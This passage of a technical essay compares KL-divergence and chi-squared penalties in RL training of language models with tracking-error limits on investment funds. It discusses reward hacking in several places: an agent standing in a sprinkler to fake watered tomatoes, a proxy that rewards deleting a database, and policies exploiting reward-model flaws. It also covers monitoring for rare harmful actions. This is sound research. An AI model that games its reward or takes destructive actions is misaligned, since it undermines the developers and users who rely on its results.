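Shah and colleagues did not test k2, but *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) did, on models that fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it left to right. In those tests, k3 produced sudden spikes in the gradient, k1 as a loss let the policy drift unconstrained, and only k2 trained stably. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of k3 but trains on the gradient of k2. That seems sensible, since the right formula for logging differs from the right one for differentiating.

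All of these results require samples from the current policy. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. To measure how far a model has drifted, an evaluator therefore needs fresh outputs from that model rather than a fixed set of stored test answers.

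### Comparing the states an agent visits

Even an exact KL divergence between two policies' actions can fail to reflect where those actions lead. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for replacing it with a chi-squared divergence between the situations the policies bring about.

They begin by defining reward hacking. A designer usually picks a proxy because it tracks the real goal under ordinary behavior. Among human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. So they require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result that still matches the base policy does not count. If the labelers' preferences are the true reward, the summarizer that copied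 whole sentences was not reward hacking, because labelers preferred its summaries to those of the original GPT-2.

The distance they use compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Their main theorem puts a floor under the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\rho,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\rho,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_\rho)}\right)$$

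Here J is a policy's average reward, R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy ρ. With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared distance of 0.11, the average proxy reward has to rise by 0.14 standard deviations before the theorem rules out reward hacking. At a distance of 100, it has to rise by 4.4 standard deviations.

The chi-squared divergence is used because the correlation determines how large the proxy's errors typically are under the base policy, but not which actions they affect. Suppose the proxy overrates deleting the database by 1,000 units. If the base policy deletes it one time in a million, the error has a standard deviation of only 1 unit, so the proxy can look accurate. If a new policy deletes it 1% of the time, the error raises the average proxy reward by 10 units. The square root of the chi-squared divergence between the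 two policies is also 10. In general, the average error can shift by at most this square root times the error's standard deviation under the base policy. The KL divergence, 0.082 in this example, gives no comparable limit, and when errors are heavy-tailed, the average error can be arbitrarily large.

A separate argument supports comparing the states an agent reaches rather than its actions. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but over time glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on action probabilities can guarantee a floor like the one above. The two kinds of distance are the same for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

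The experiments tested the idea in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was commuting time. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the diabetes proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. In the chatbot task, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one. In a grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but could instead stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato appear watered. The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, using the penalty strength that worked best for that method. Higher is better throughout.

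| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

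Comparing states produced nearly all of the gain on the diabetes task, while chi-squared produced most of it on the tomato task. In the pandemic simulator, agents trained with any of the penalties did far worse than one trained on the true reward. On the chatbot task, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a gap smaller than the spread among the KL runs. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. The results support comparing states for agents that act over many steps, but they are weaker evidence for changing the penalty on chatbots.

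### Where the chi-squared distance falls short

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that this network had received too few updates, and that policies still went to states the base policy never visited. Training the discriminator longer reduced these visits a good deal.

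In the pandemic and diabetes simulators, the discriminator flagged no such places for any method. Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that it may have missed rare events, and they leave the problem open. The problem is serious because the case for chi-squared depends on rare events. If a discriminator overestimated the reference's deletion rate as one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the estimated divergence would fall from 100 to about 1.

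They also object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty for deviation using the true reward, which a developer does not have. The original theorem's guaranteed minimum gain is also lower than it needs to be, and their tighter version gives the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, a chi-squared distance of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations, the original theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.40 standard deviations and the tighter version guarantees 0.46. The tighter version still needs a value for the correlation, which a developer can only estimate.

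Sometimes no penalty makes the intended behavior score highest, whichever distance measure is used. Suppose the intended behavior gains 2 units of proxy reward at a distance of 4, and a hack gains 10 at a distance of 6. The intended behavior beats staying at the reference only if the penalty is below 0.5 per unit of distance, and it beats the hack only if the penalty is above 4. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this situation in four grid worlds. Their reference was a policy trained in a safe version of each world and then frozen. They checked whether any penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both that reference and a hacking policy.

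With chi-squared distances between occupancy measures, and policies that took a random action 5% of the time, a workable penalty weight existed in 6, 4, 3 and 0 of ten runs in the four worlds. With KL, the counts were 4, 5, 0 and 0. When the policies were instead randomized by choosing better actions with higher probability, both distances worked in all ten runs in one world and in none in the other three. The test is demanding, since a penalized agent might improve on the reference without reaching the best available policy. The result also depends heavily on the reference, and a better distance is of limited help if the intended behavior is far from the default.

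### Two measures for a fund

Clients of fund managers can measure choices and results separately. Let a be the fund's weight in each stock minus the index's weight. Active share is half the sum of the absolute values of a, so it depends only on holdings. Tracking error comes in a forecast and a realized form:

$$\text{forecast: } \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,\sigma_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{realized: } \operatorname{Stdev}\!\left(R_{\text{fund},t}-R_{\text{index},t}\right)$$

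The forecast combines today's holdings with estimated covariances, σ, which describe how much each pair of stocks moves together. The realized figure uses only past returns. Suppose an index holds two banks and an oil company, each with a volatility of 20% a year. The banks have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and zero with the oil company.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Oil company | Active share | Forecast tracking error |
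|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Fund X | 70% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Fund Y | 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 5.6% |

Fund X's holdings differ more from the index, but it has only swapped one bank for another that behaves much the same. Fund Y has moved less money but made a bet on oil. The tracking error forecast also depends on the correlations staying the same. If the correlation between the banks drops to 0.5, Fund X's tracking error rises to 6.0% and Fund Y's falls to 5.3%, even though neither manager has traded.

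Besides Petajisto's, another real case of active share and tracking error disagreeing comes from Fideres, a consultancy that works on closet-indexing claims and so has an interest in how people identify such funds. Fund A had an active share of 22% and a tracking error of 7.81%, while Fund B had 75% and 4.4%. A client who looked only at active share would have suspected Fund A of closet indexing, though its returns strayed furthest from the index. Fideres identified a third fund as a closet indexer, with an active share of 45% and a tracking error of 1.35%, partly on the basis of other measures. Fideres calculated tracking error from a single quarter's daily returns and annualized it, so one unusual episode could account for much of Fund A's figure.

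Dividing a fund's tracking error by its active share gives the volatility of its bets, meaning the stocks it overweights measured against those it underweights. This is about 36% a year for Fund A, which made small bets on something very volatile, and 6% for Fund B, which made large bets that mostly canceled out.

*How Active Is Your Fund Manager* (Cremers and Petajisto, 2007; journal version 2009) classifies funds by both active share and tracking error. It uses active share as a proxy for stock picking, and tracking error as a proxy for bets on characteristics that many stocks share, such as their industry.

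| | Low tracking error | High tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| **High active share** | Diversified stock picking | Concentrated stock picking |
| **Low active share** | Closet indexing | Factor bets, such as on an industry |

An openly passive index fund has a tracking error and an active share close to zero. Active share adds a lot of information because funds with similar tracking errors can have very different active shares. According to a summary by LeCompte, who reviews investment research, funds in the sample studied with tracking errors of 4% to 6% had active shares from 30% to 100%.

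A variant of tracking error compares a fund with a scaled version of its index. Danieli, Harris and Pichini (2020), in *Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes*, explain that Cremers and Petajisto regress the fund's returns on the index's and take the standard deviation of the residuals. If a fund keeps 80% of its money in the index and 20% in cash, and the index has a volatility of 15%, the fund's ordinary tracking error is 3%. The regression version is zero, because the fund's return is always 80% of the index's return plus the interest on the cash.

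### Using more than one measure for an AI agent

The distance between the states visited is somewhat closer to tracking error than the distance between action probabilities, because it reflects where an agent's choices lead. A developer who trains agents for long tasks has good reason to record both. Neither would reliably reveal the database deletion, because a single act by an agent can do lasting damage, whereas a fund's clients mostly worry about swings that show up in returns within a few years.

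To catch rare harmful actions that an average would hide, the developer can keep the largest log-ratios as well as their average. A language model's training code already computes log-ratios for each sampled token, so adding them up over the tokens of one action requires no extra runs. If the agent deletes the database 1% of the time, the decision whether to delete contributes only 0.08 nats to the average, but any sampled deletion has a log-ratio of 9.2. A sample of 300 such decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one deletion. Harmless changes of wording will also produce large ratios, so someone has to read the cases with large ratios to find the harmful ones. Harms much rarer than 1% will usually not appear in a sample of that size.

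## How the price or the cap is set

The client or developer decides how much distance to allow by setting either a price per unit of distance or a cap on the total. With a few assumptions, one can calculate how far an agent should move from its default at a given price and how much it will gain. The calculation is almost the same for a fund as for a language model.

### What a given price buys

Say a fund manager's information ratio, IR, stays the same however large her bets are. Her expected return above the index is then IR × TE, where TE is her tracking error. If the client charges λ (lambda) for each unit of variance, which is tracking error squared, the best tracking error maximizes

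$$\mathrm{IR}\times\mathrm{TE} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TE}^2$$

A little more tracking error adds to the return at the rate IR and to the charge at the rate 2λ × TE. The two rates are equal at

$$\mathrm{TE}^* = \frac{\mathrm{IR}}{2\lambda}$$

With an IR of 0.5 and a λ of 0.0625 per squared percentage point, the manager should take 4% of tracking error, and the client can expect to beat the index by 2 points a year. The charge is 0.0625 × 4², or 1 point, half the expected gain.

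For a language model, the best policy is the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β). Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this the "reward-tilted reference". How far the tilt moves the model depends on how widely rewards vary among the reference's own outputs. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tilt produces another bell curve of the same width, shifted upward by σ²/β:

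$$e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{\,r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\beta)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Two bell curves of width σ whose means are d apart have a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²). Putting in σ²/β for d gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The table applies these formulas with σ = 1. The last column shows how rarely the reference policy would produce an output at least as good as the new policy's average.

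| β | Distance (nats) | Gain in reward | Penalty | Reference matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 time in 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 time in 44 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 time in 32,000 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 time in 10²³ |

Halving β doubles the model's gain and quadruples its KL divergence from the default. Halving λ has the same effect on the fund if its distance from the benchmark is measured as variance. For example, when tracking error rises from 4% to 8%, the expected gain rises from 2 points to 4 and the variance from 16 to 64. KL divergence therefore corresponds to tracking error squared, so a model with twice the KL budget of another is like a fund with about 1.4 times the tracking error. For both the model and the fund, the penalty at the optimum is half the gain.

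### Where the formulas fail

The fund formula assumes that the manager's tenth bet is as good as her first. Most managers cannot sell short, so once they hold none of a stock they dislike, they have to look for other bets. The formula also requires an estimate of skill. If a client assumes an information ratio of 0.5 and the real one is 0.25, the fund with 4% tracking error gains 1 point and the charge is 1 point, so the client gets no net benefit for taking the risk.

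The model formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and that rewards are normally distributed far into the tail. These assumptions matter in the bottom row of the table, where the formula gives a gain of 10 standard deviations for the β and reward scale that Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles. Real reward models are unlikely to produce scores that high.

In mathematics or programming, the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy is right half the time, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the best policy's accuracy from 88% to 98% and increases its distance from the reference from 0.33 to 0.60 nats. Even with β close to zero, that distance goes no higher than 0.69 nats, because at that point every answer is right.

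If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves β alone, the KL divergence grows a hundredfold. A value of β copied from someone else's recipe therefore means little without the reward's scale, while a cap in nats doesn't depend on that scale. The formula also gives the effect of a given β without showing which β is right. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal with a positive correlation, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy, and the best β would be close to zero. The reason to set β higher is that proxies fail in ways the normal distribution leaves out, and developers mostly discover those failures by trial and error.

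### Limits in fund mandates

Clients rarely write λ into a contract, but one can work it out from the return and tracking error they ask for. The Swiss pension fund mentioned earlier wanted to beat its index by 1.5 points with a tracking error of 6 to 8 points. If we take the tracking error as 7 points, that combination is the best choice for a client whose λ is about 0.015, a quarter of the λ in the example above.

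A client can also start from the shortfall it could bear. If a manager has no skill and the gap between her return and the index's is normally distributed, a fund with a 4% tracking error trails its index by more than 4 points about one year in six, and by more than 8 points about one year in 44. A board that would dismiss its manager after an 8-point shortfall should expect bad luck alone to cause a dismissal about once in 44 years. With a 6% tracking error, the same shortfall happens about one year in 11.

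Norway's Ministry of Finance limits the volatility of its sovereign wealth fund's return relative to the index to 1.25 percentage points. Using the whole limit adds little to the fund's total risk. If the index has a volatility of 12% a year and the manager's bets are unrelated to it, the fund's volatility rises to only 12.06%. So the limit mainly determines how much of the result depends on the manager's decisions rather than the ministry's choice of index. A manager without skill who used the whole limit would trail the index by more than 1.25 points in about one year in six.

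In practice the fund uses only 0.4 points, about a third of its limit. With an information ratio of 0.5, the best choice would be 1.25 points if λ were 0.2, and 0.4 points if λ were 0.63. The managers are behaving as if the penalty for deviations were three times what the cap implies, or as if they had a third of the assumed skill.

Managers have good reason to leave some room below the cap, because expected tracking error is a forecast that rises when markets become more volatile, even if the manager does not trade. If volatility doubles and correlations stay the same, a fund at 0.4 points goes to 0.8, which is still allowed. A fund at 1.0 would go to 2.0 and have to unwind its positions in a falling market. A cap meant to hold in a crisis therefore has to be well above the level the client wants in ordinary years, so it does little to restrain the manager in those years.

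### From a controller to a fixed price

To hold training runs at a target divergence, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β with a simple controller. After each batch of outputs, it compared the measured KL divergence, D, with the target, D₀:

$$e = \frac{D}{D_0} - 1 \;\;\text{(held between }-0.2\text{ and }0.2\text{)}, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,e\,\beta_{\text{old}}$$

The first formula calculates the error as a percentage of the target and caps it at 20% in either direction. The second changes β by a tenth of that percentage. Suppose the target is 6 nats and β is 0.1. A reading of 9 nats is 50% too high, so the controller caps the error at 20% and raises β by 2%, to 0.102. A reading of 5.7 nats is 5% too low, so β falls by 0.5%, to 0.0995.

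The cutoff limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Under the bell-curve formula, β must double to bring a policy back from 24 nats to 6. The slow response keeps one noisy reading from disrupting training, but it also means that a policy that suddenly finds a flaw in the reward model can exploit it for many updates before β has risen enough. Lambert describes an earlier scheme, from 2017, that doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the 2019 method and lets the user set the speed of adjustment.

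The controller still needs a target, which researchers have chosen from experience. In a typical case, *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training a model to write in several styles at once, with a search over starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4 and adaptive control during training. The researchers discarded any run that ended above 20 nats because, in their experience, larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. They applied this cap after training, by choosing among finished models.

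Most developers who keep the penalty now use a small, fixed β. According to Lambert, the widely used TRL library lost its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a constant β of 0.05. The controller was useful mainly for making experiments comparable, which probably matters less to someone who only wants one good model.

Even a small β can have a strong effect. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that writes programs for graphics processors over several rounds of feedback. Its developers tried a β of 0.001 to stop the model from producing nonsensical and repetitive outputs, but the reward then leveled off, while it kept rising with no penalty. They instead stabilized training by limiting the size of each update. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a KL penalty in the second stage of training pulled the model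 back until its divergence from the reference was close to zero.

The formula for the optimum does not explain these results. With a reward of 1 for success and a β of 0.001, it multiplies the probability of a successful answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which amounts to no restraint. One possible cause is the k3 estimator, which Skywork's developers used as a loss. If the policy makes a token much rarer than it was under the reference, k3 pushes its probability back up with a force that has no upper limit. Another possible cause is that training stops well short of the optimum, so the penalty competes with the reward at every update. In either case, a developer cannot tell from β alone how closely the penalty will hold the model to the reference, and has to monitor the divergence during training.

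### Recipes without a price on the reference

The 2026 recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax do not penalize distance from a reference policy. GLM-5's developers started from a method with a KL penalty and removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes have had no reference policy since K2.

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) compared terminal agents trained with and without a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The tasks often took more than 20 steps, and training runs tended to collapse after about 300 updates. The paper reports that the penalty softened the collapses but lowered the reward, but it gives no figures, so the size of either effect is hard to judge. Trained without the penalty, a model with 9 billion parameters improved from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of terminal tasks. It also improved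 on tasks it had not trained on, from 44.0% to 53.5% on a set of real software bugs and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME mathematics problems. At least on these tests, training without the penalty did not make the model lose its other skills.

In *Turn-PPO* (2025), removing the penalty from an agent's training helped slightly but only delayed the crash, whereas a penalty softened the collapses in the other project. Neither result suggests that distance from the reference was the underlying cause.

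Lambert gives two reasons why developers can do without the penalty. A program that checks answers is much harder to over-optimize than a reward model. Reinforcement learning also tends to stay near its starting point even without the penalty, since it usually finds a policy close to the original among the many that solve a new task. In a training run of the open model OLMo 2 with β at zero, the divergence rose for a while and then wandered, which he calls a healthy shape. Both reasons depend on the reward, because training tends to push the model toward a distant policy if a flawed reward scores that policy higher.

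### Limits on distance from the sampling policy

These recipes still limit distance, but they measure it from a different baseline. A large training run uses one copy of the model to generate outputs and another to learn from them. The copies run on different software, which rounds numbers differently, and the generating copy may also be a few updates old. The learning step needs the probability of each output at the time the model wrote it, and small errors multiply across tokens. If the two copies disagree by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, they disagree by a factor of 22,000 on a text of 10,000 tokens. Ivison and colleagues saw no instability in pilot runs with fewer than five turns, but increasing instability after ten.

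| Recipe | Baseline | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | The same policy in the generating software | Ignore tokens whose two probabilities have a ratio outside 0.5 to 2 |
| Ivison and colleagues | The generating copy, up to four steps old | Ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than about 0.1 |

The two rules drop different tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the first rule drops it because the ratio is 3, but the second keeps it because the difference is only 0.002. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.65, the second rule drops the token and the first keeps it. The second rule has the advantage of not discarding a rare token over a trivial change. But a rare token may be the first step of a rare and harmful action, and a limit on the difference lets its probability triple.

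A third method limits the whole update instead of individual tokens. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at NVIDIA, predicts how far a proposed update would move the model's next-token probabilities, and shrinks the update if the predicted KL divergence is over budget. The divergence grows with the square of the update's size, so the method halves an update predicted to use four times the budget. In the main experiments, the budget fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats per token as training went on.

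Total drift can vary widely under such a limit on each update. At 0.00002 nats per update, a hundred updates that all push in the same direction produce a divergence of about 0.2 nats per token, because the steps add up and the divergence grows with the square of their sum. If the updates go in unrelated directions, the total is about 0.002. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, these totals come to 200 nats and 2 nats. Unlike a limit on each update, a penalty for diverging from the original model would distinguish the two cases.

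A small gap also doesn't show that training is going well. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares methods for training agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. Two methods ended with nearly the same divergence from the sampling policy, about 0.0033 nats, but one reached a reward of 0.337 and the other at most 0.30.

GLM-5's developers did return to a fixed baseline at the end. Training on one goal after another had worn away some of the model's earlier skills. In a last stage, they therefore took checkpoints from previous stages as teachers and rewarded the model, token by token, with

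$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi}$$

Averaged over the model's own outputs, this reward is the negative reverse KL divergence from the teacher. The developers had dropped the penalty for distance earlier in training, then trained the model for a while on almost nothing but that penalty. This order may be sensible, since it lets the model explore freely first. But the later stage only restores what the teachers already did, and it covers only the kinds of prompts that the developers choose for it.

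### Whether one budget suits every model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that a KL budget tuned on a small model may not work on a large one. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others replaced it with a bonus for varied output, which needs no reference model.

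Without the KL penalty, the smallest and largest models moved steadily further from the reference but did not immediately collapse. The middle-sized model reached similar divergences and became badly over-optimized. With the penalty, the largest model trained stably and used only a small part of the divergence it might have been allowed. Because the middle-sized model behaved differently from the other two, these results don't give a rule for scaling a budget with model size. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

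Their results are also relevant to the recipes above. They tightened the clip on each update to as little as 0.0001 for the middle model, but the model still drifted faster and faster until it was over-optimized. Unlike the clip and the bonus, the KL penalty pulls a policy back toward the reference more strongly the further it drifts. Their reward was a learned model of preferences, and the case for keeping a reference is strongest with that kind of reward.

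Other evidence points to a limit shared across models. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model and four Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with many different settings. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in all five models at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token, which the researchers took as their budget.

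The two findings are compatible, because over-optimization of a particular reward can start long before a model breaks in general and its helpfulness collapses. So 0.3 nats per token looks more like an outer limit than a target. It is also a generous limit, allowing 22 nats for a 75-token summary and 300 nats for a 1,000-token answer, whereas Ziegler and colleagues aimed for totals of 6 and 10. A cap per token automatically gives longer answers a larger budget, and a developer has to decide whether they should get one.

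### Budgets in units of lost performance

Sabbaghi and colleagues also derive what a cap is worth as protection. They ask how much reward a model could lose if later training moved it in the worst possible direction within a budget of ρ nats. For small budgets, the answer is approximately

$$\text{largest loss} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$$

The earlier formula for the gain, with its sign reversed, also limits the loss. If the reward is normally distributed, a budget of 2 nats allows a loss of 2 standard deviations as well as a gain of 2. A developer could therefore choose a tolerable loss and calculate the cap from it. A loss of half a standard deviation, for example, gives a cap of 0.125 nats. That is far stricter than the budgets people use, partly because it guards against the worst case, which training does not normally aim for. The calculation requires the standard deviation of the true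 reward, which the developer does not observe, and the guarantee would not hold if the reward had heavy tails.

Instead of converting a distance into a loss, one can limit the loss directly. Wu and colleagues did this in 2016 in *Conservative Bandits*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and learns what each one pays only by trying it. Wu and colleagues added a default action and required that, at every point in time and with high probability, the agent's choices so far be worth nearly as much as the default would have been:

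$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

Here μ₀ is the average payoff of the default, μ with the subscript a is the average payoff of the action the agent chose in round s, and α is the share of the default's earnings that the agent may give up. Suppose the default earns $100 a day and α is 5%. Each day on the default then adds $5 to the budget. An untried action might earn nothing, so the agent must spend 19 days on the default before trying it once. The $1,900 earned by then is exactly 95% of what 20 days on the default would have earned. If the action turns out to be worth $110 a day, using it adds to the budget. The agent has to value uncertain actions at the low end of the range consistent with its data, so early on it mostly sticks to the default.

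Unlike a KL penalty, this kind of budget measures a departure by how much worse the result is. Rewording an answer uses none of the budget if the new answer is just as good, however many nats the change adds. Deleting a customer's database uses up the budget at once, even if the agent does it so rarely that it adds only 0.08 nats, as long as the payoff includes the damage. But the agent has to be able to recover from the loss and learn from it, because a guarantee about the average over many rounds is of little help after a disaster.

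*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) applies a related budget to a business that runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. A simulator fitted to past sales recommends how much to stock. Demand may have changed since then, and the sales data can hide the change. If a shop sells out, its owner can't tell whether customers would have bought more. The only way to find out is to order more than the simulator recommends.

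Their budget limits the loss from such departures. With a budget of zero, the business follows the simulator and may update it from the sales it happens to make. With an unlimited budget, it can try other orders at any unit at any time, and a run of bad orders can bankrupt it. With a finite budget, it can run an experiment, trying other orders at a random sample of units for a period fixed in advance. They prove that every departure costs something where nothing has changed and the untried order is worse, so a business cannot look for hidden changes without risking a loss.

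In a simulation of vending machines, the best budget depended on how much stocking mistakes cost and how widely demand had shifted. If mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original simulator's recommendations by more than a few percent. If mistakes cost a lot and demand had shifted at only a few machines, updating from ordinary sales did best. When demand had shifted at many machines, experiments did best in most cases, though one method of unlimited exploration did better when demand changed most slowly.

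The weak point is how the business measures the loss. It cannot observe what a unit would have earned by following the recommendation, so Parikh and colleagues calculate the loss with the latest version of the simulator. Their proof that the budget limits the real loss applies to a system that has not changed since the simulator was fitted. If the simulator estimates that each trial order loses $2, a budget of $20 allows ten trials. If demand has shifted and each trial actually loses $15, the business loses $150 while its records show $20. The forecast behind a fund's tracking-error limit has the same weakness because it relies on old correlations. In both cases, the limit is least reliable after conditions have changed, when the client or owner needs it most.

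A developer using such a budget for a language model would have to score the loss with a measure that the agent does not train on, such as human checks of a sample of its work. The proxy reward would not work, because an agent that has found a flaw in it scores higher than the baseline, so its departures would count as gains and increase the budget for further departures. Human checks are expensive. This is one reason developers use a distance in nats, since they can calculate it without knowing whether the agent has done well.

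## How the budget is divided and where it is spent

A limit on total distance leaves open who uses it and on what. A pension fund usually splits one tracking-error limit among several managers, and a language model's KL divergence accumulates over every token it writes.

### Adding up several managers

Suppose one manager's bets alone would give a pension fund a tracking error of 3%, and another's would give it 4%. If c is the correlation between their returns relative to the index, the fund's tracking error is

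$$\mathrm{TE} = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 2c \times 3 \times 4}$$

A manager's contribution to tracking error is the covariance between her relative return and the whole fund's, divided by the fund's tracking error. The contributions add up to the fund's tracking error.

| Correlation | Fund's tracking error | Contribution of the 3% manager | Contribution of the 4% manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
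| 0.5 | 6.1% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the 3% manager accounts for 41% of the fund's variance by this method, but replacing her with an index fund would cut the variance by 57%, because that would also remove the overlap between the two managers. *Budgeting and Monitoring the Risk of Defined Benefit Pension Funds* (Sharpe, 2001) warns against treating such shares as separate pieces of risk when returns are correlated. Sharpe reads them as implied forecasts. If the client has divided the money in the best possible way, a manager with 41% of the variance must be expected to earn 41% of the extra return.

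Sharpe measures returns against cash instead of an index, but the algebra is the same. In his example of a large pension fund, managers of domestic stocks managed 45% of the money and accounted for 60% of the risk budget. The client then compares each manager's current share of the risk with the budgeted share, often with zones for acceptable, doubtful and unacceptable gaps. A manager can drift out of the acceptable zone without trading, for instance when another manager buys similar stocks.

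### Giving more room to better bets

When bets are uncorrelated, their variances add, so a price λ on the fund's variance splits into a separate charge for each bet. The best size for each is then its own information ratio divided by 2λ, as in the earlier formula for a single manager. Blitz and Hottinga (2001), in *Tracking Error Allocation*, derive the same rule from a cap. Whatever the total, each bet should get tracking error in proportion to its information ratio. They worked at the Dutch asset manager Robeco, and illustrate the rule with a global fund of stocks and bonds:

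| Decision | Expected information ratio | Target tracking error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks against bonds | 0.2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Countries, stocks | 0.2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Countries, bonds | 0.3 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Currencies | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Choice of stocks | 0.4 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Choice of bonds | 0.4 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Whole fund | 0.7 | 3.5% | 5.0% |

The fund as a whole has a better ratio of expected outperformance to tracking error than any of its parts. At 3.5% tracking error, its expected return is 2.45 points a year above its index, compared with 1.4 points if it used the whole risk budget for choosing stocks. Weak bets therefore deserve some of the budget, as long as they are better than chance and independent of the others.

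For decisions that the manager makes only occasionally, when several signals agree, the limits are higher than the targets. The fund needs a cap of 5% to average 3.5%. This is another reason, besides caution, that a fund can be well below its cap most of the time.

Equal stakes don't give equal tracking errors. In another of their examples, a manager bets 10% of the fund on one country's stocks over another's, 10% on its bonds and 10% on its currency. She is right about bonds and currencies but wrong about stocks, and the fund trails its index by 0.4 points because the two countries' returns differed by 24 points on stocks and only 8 on bonds. With 5% on stocks, 15% on bonds and 10% on currency, which equalizes the tracking errors, the same forecasts beat the index by 1.2 points.

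Using a single β divides a language model's budget by much the same rule. Under the bell-curve formula, a decision gets σ²/(2β²) nats, where σ is the spread in reward due to that decision. If the choice of method affects the reward twice as much as the choice of notation, and the two are independent, the choice of method gets four times as many nats. This division is the best one if the reward is right, but if the proxy reward exaggerates a decision's payoff, that decision also gets a large share.

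### How much of a view reaches the portfolio

A manager may know exactly which bets she wants and still be unable to make them. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002), in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, introduced the transfer coefficient to measure the loss. It is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the positions she takes, with both adjusted for risk. If the stocks' returns are uncorrelated apart from the market, it is approximately

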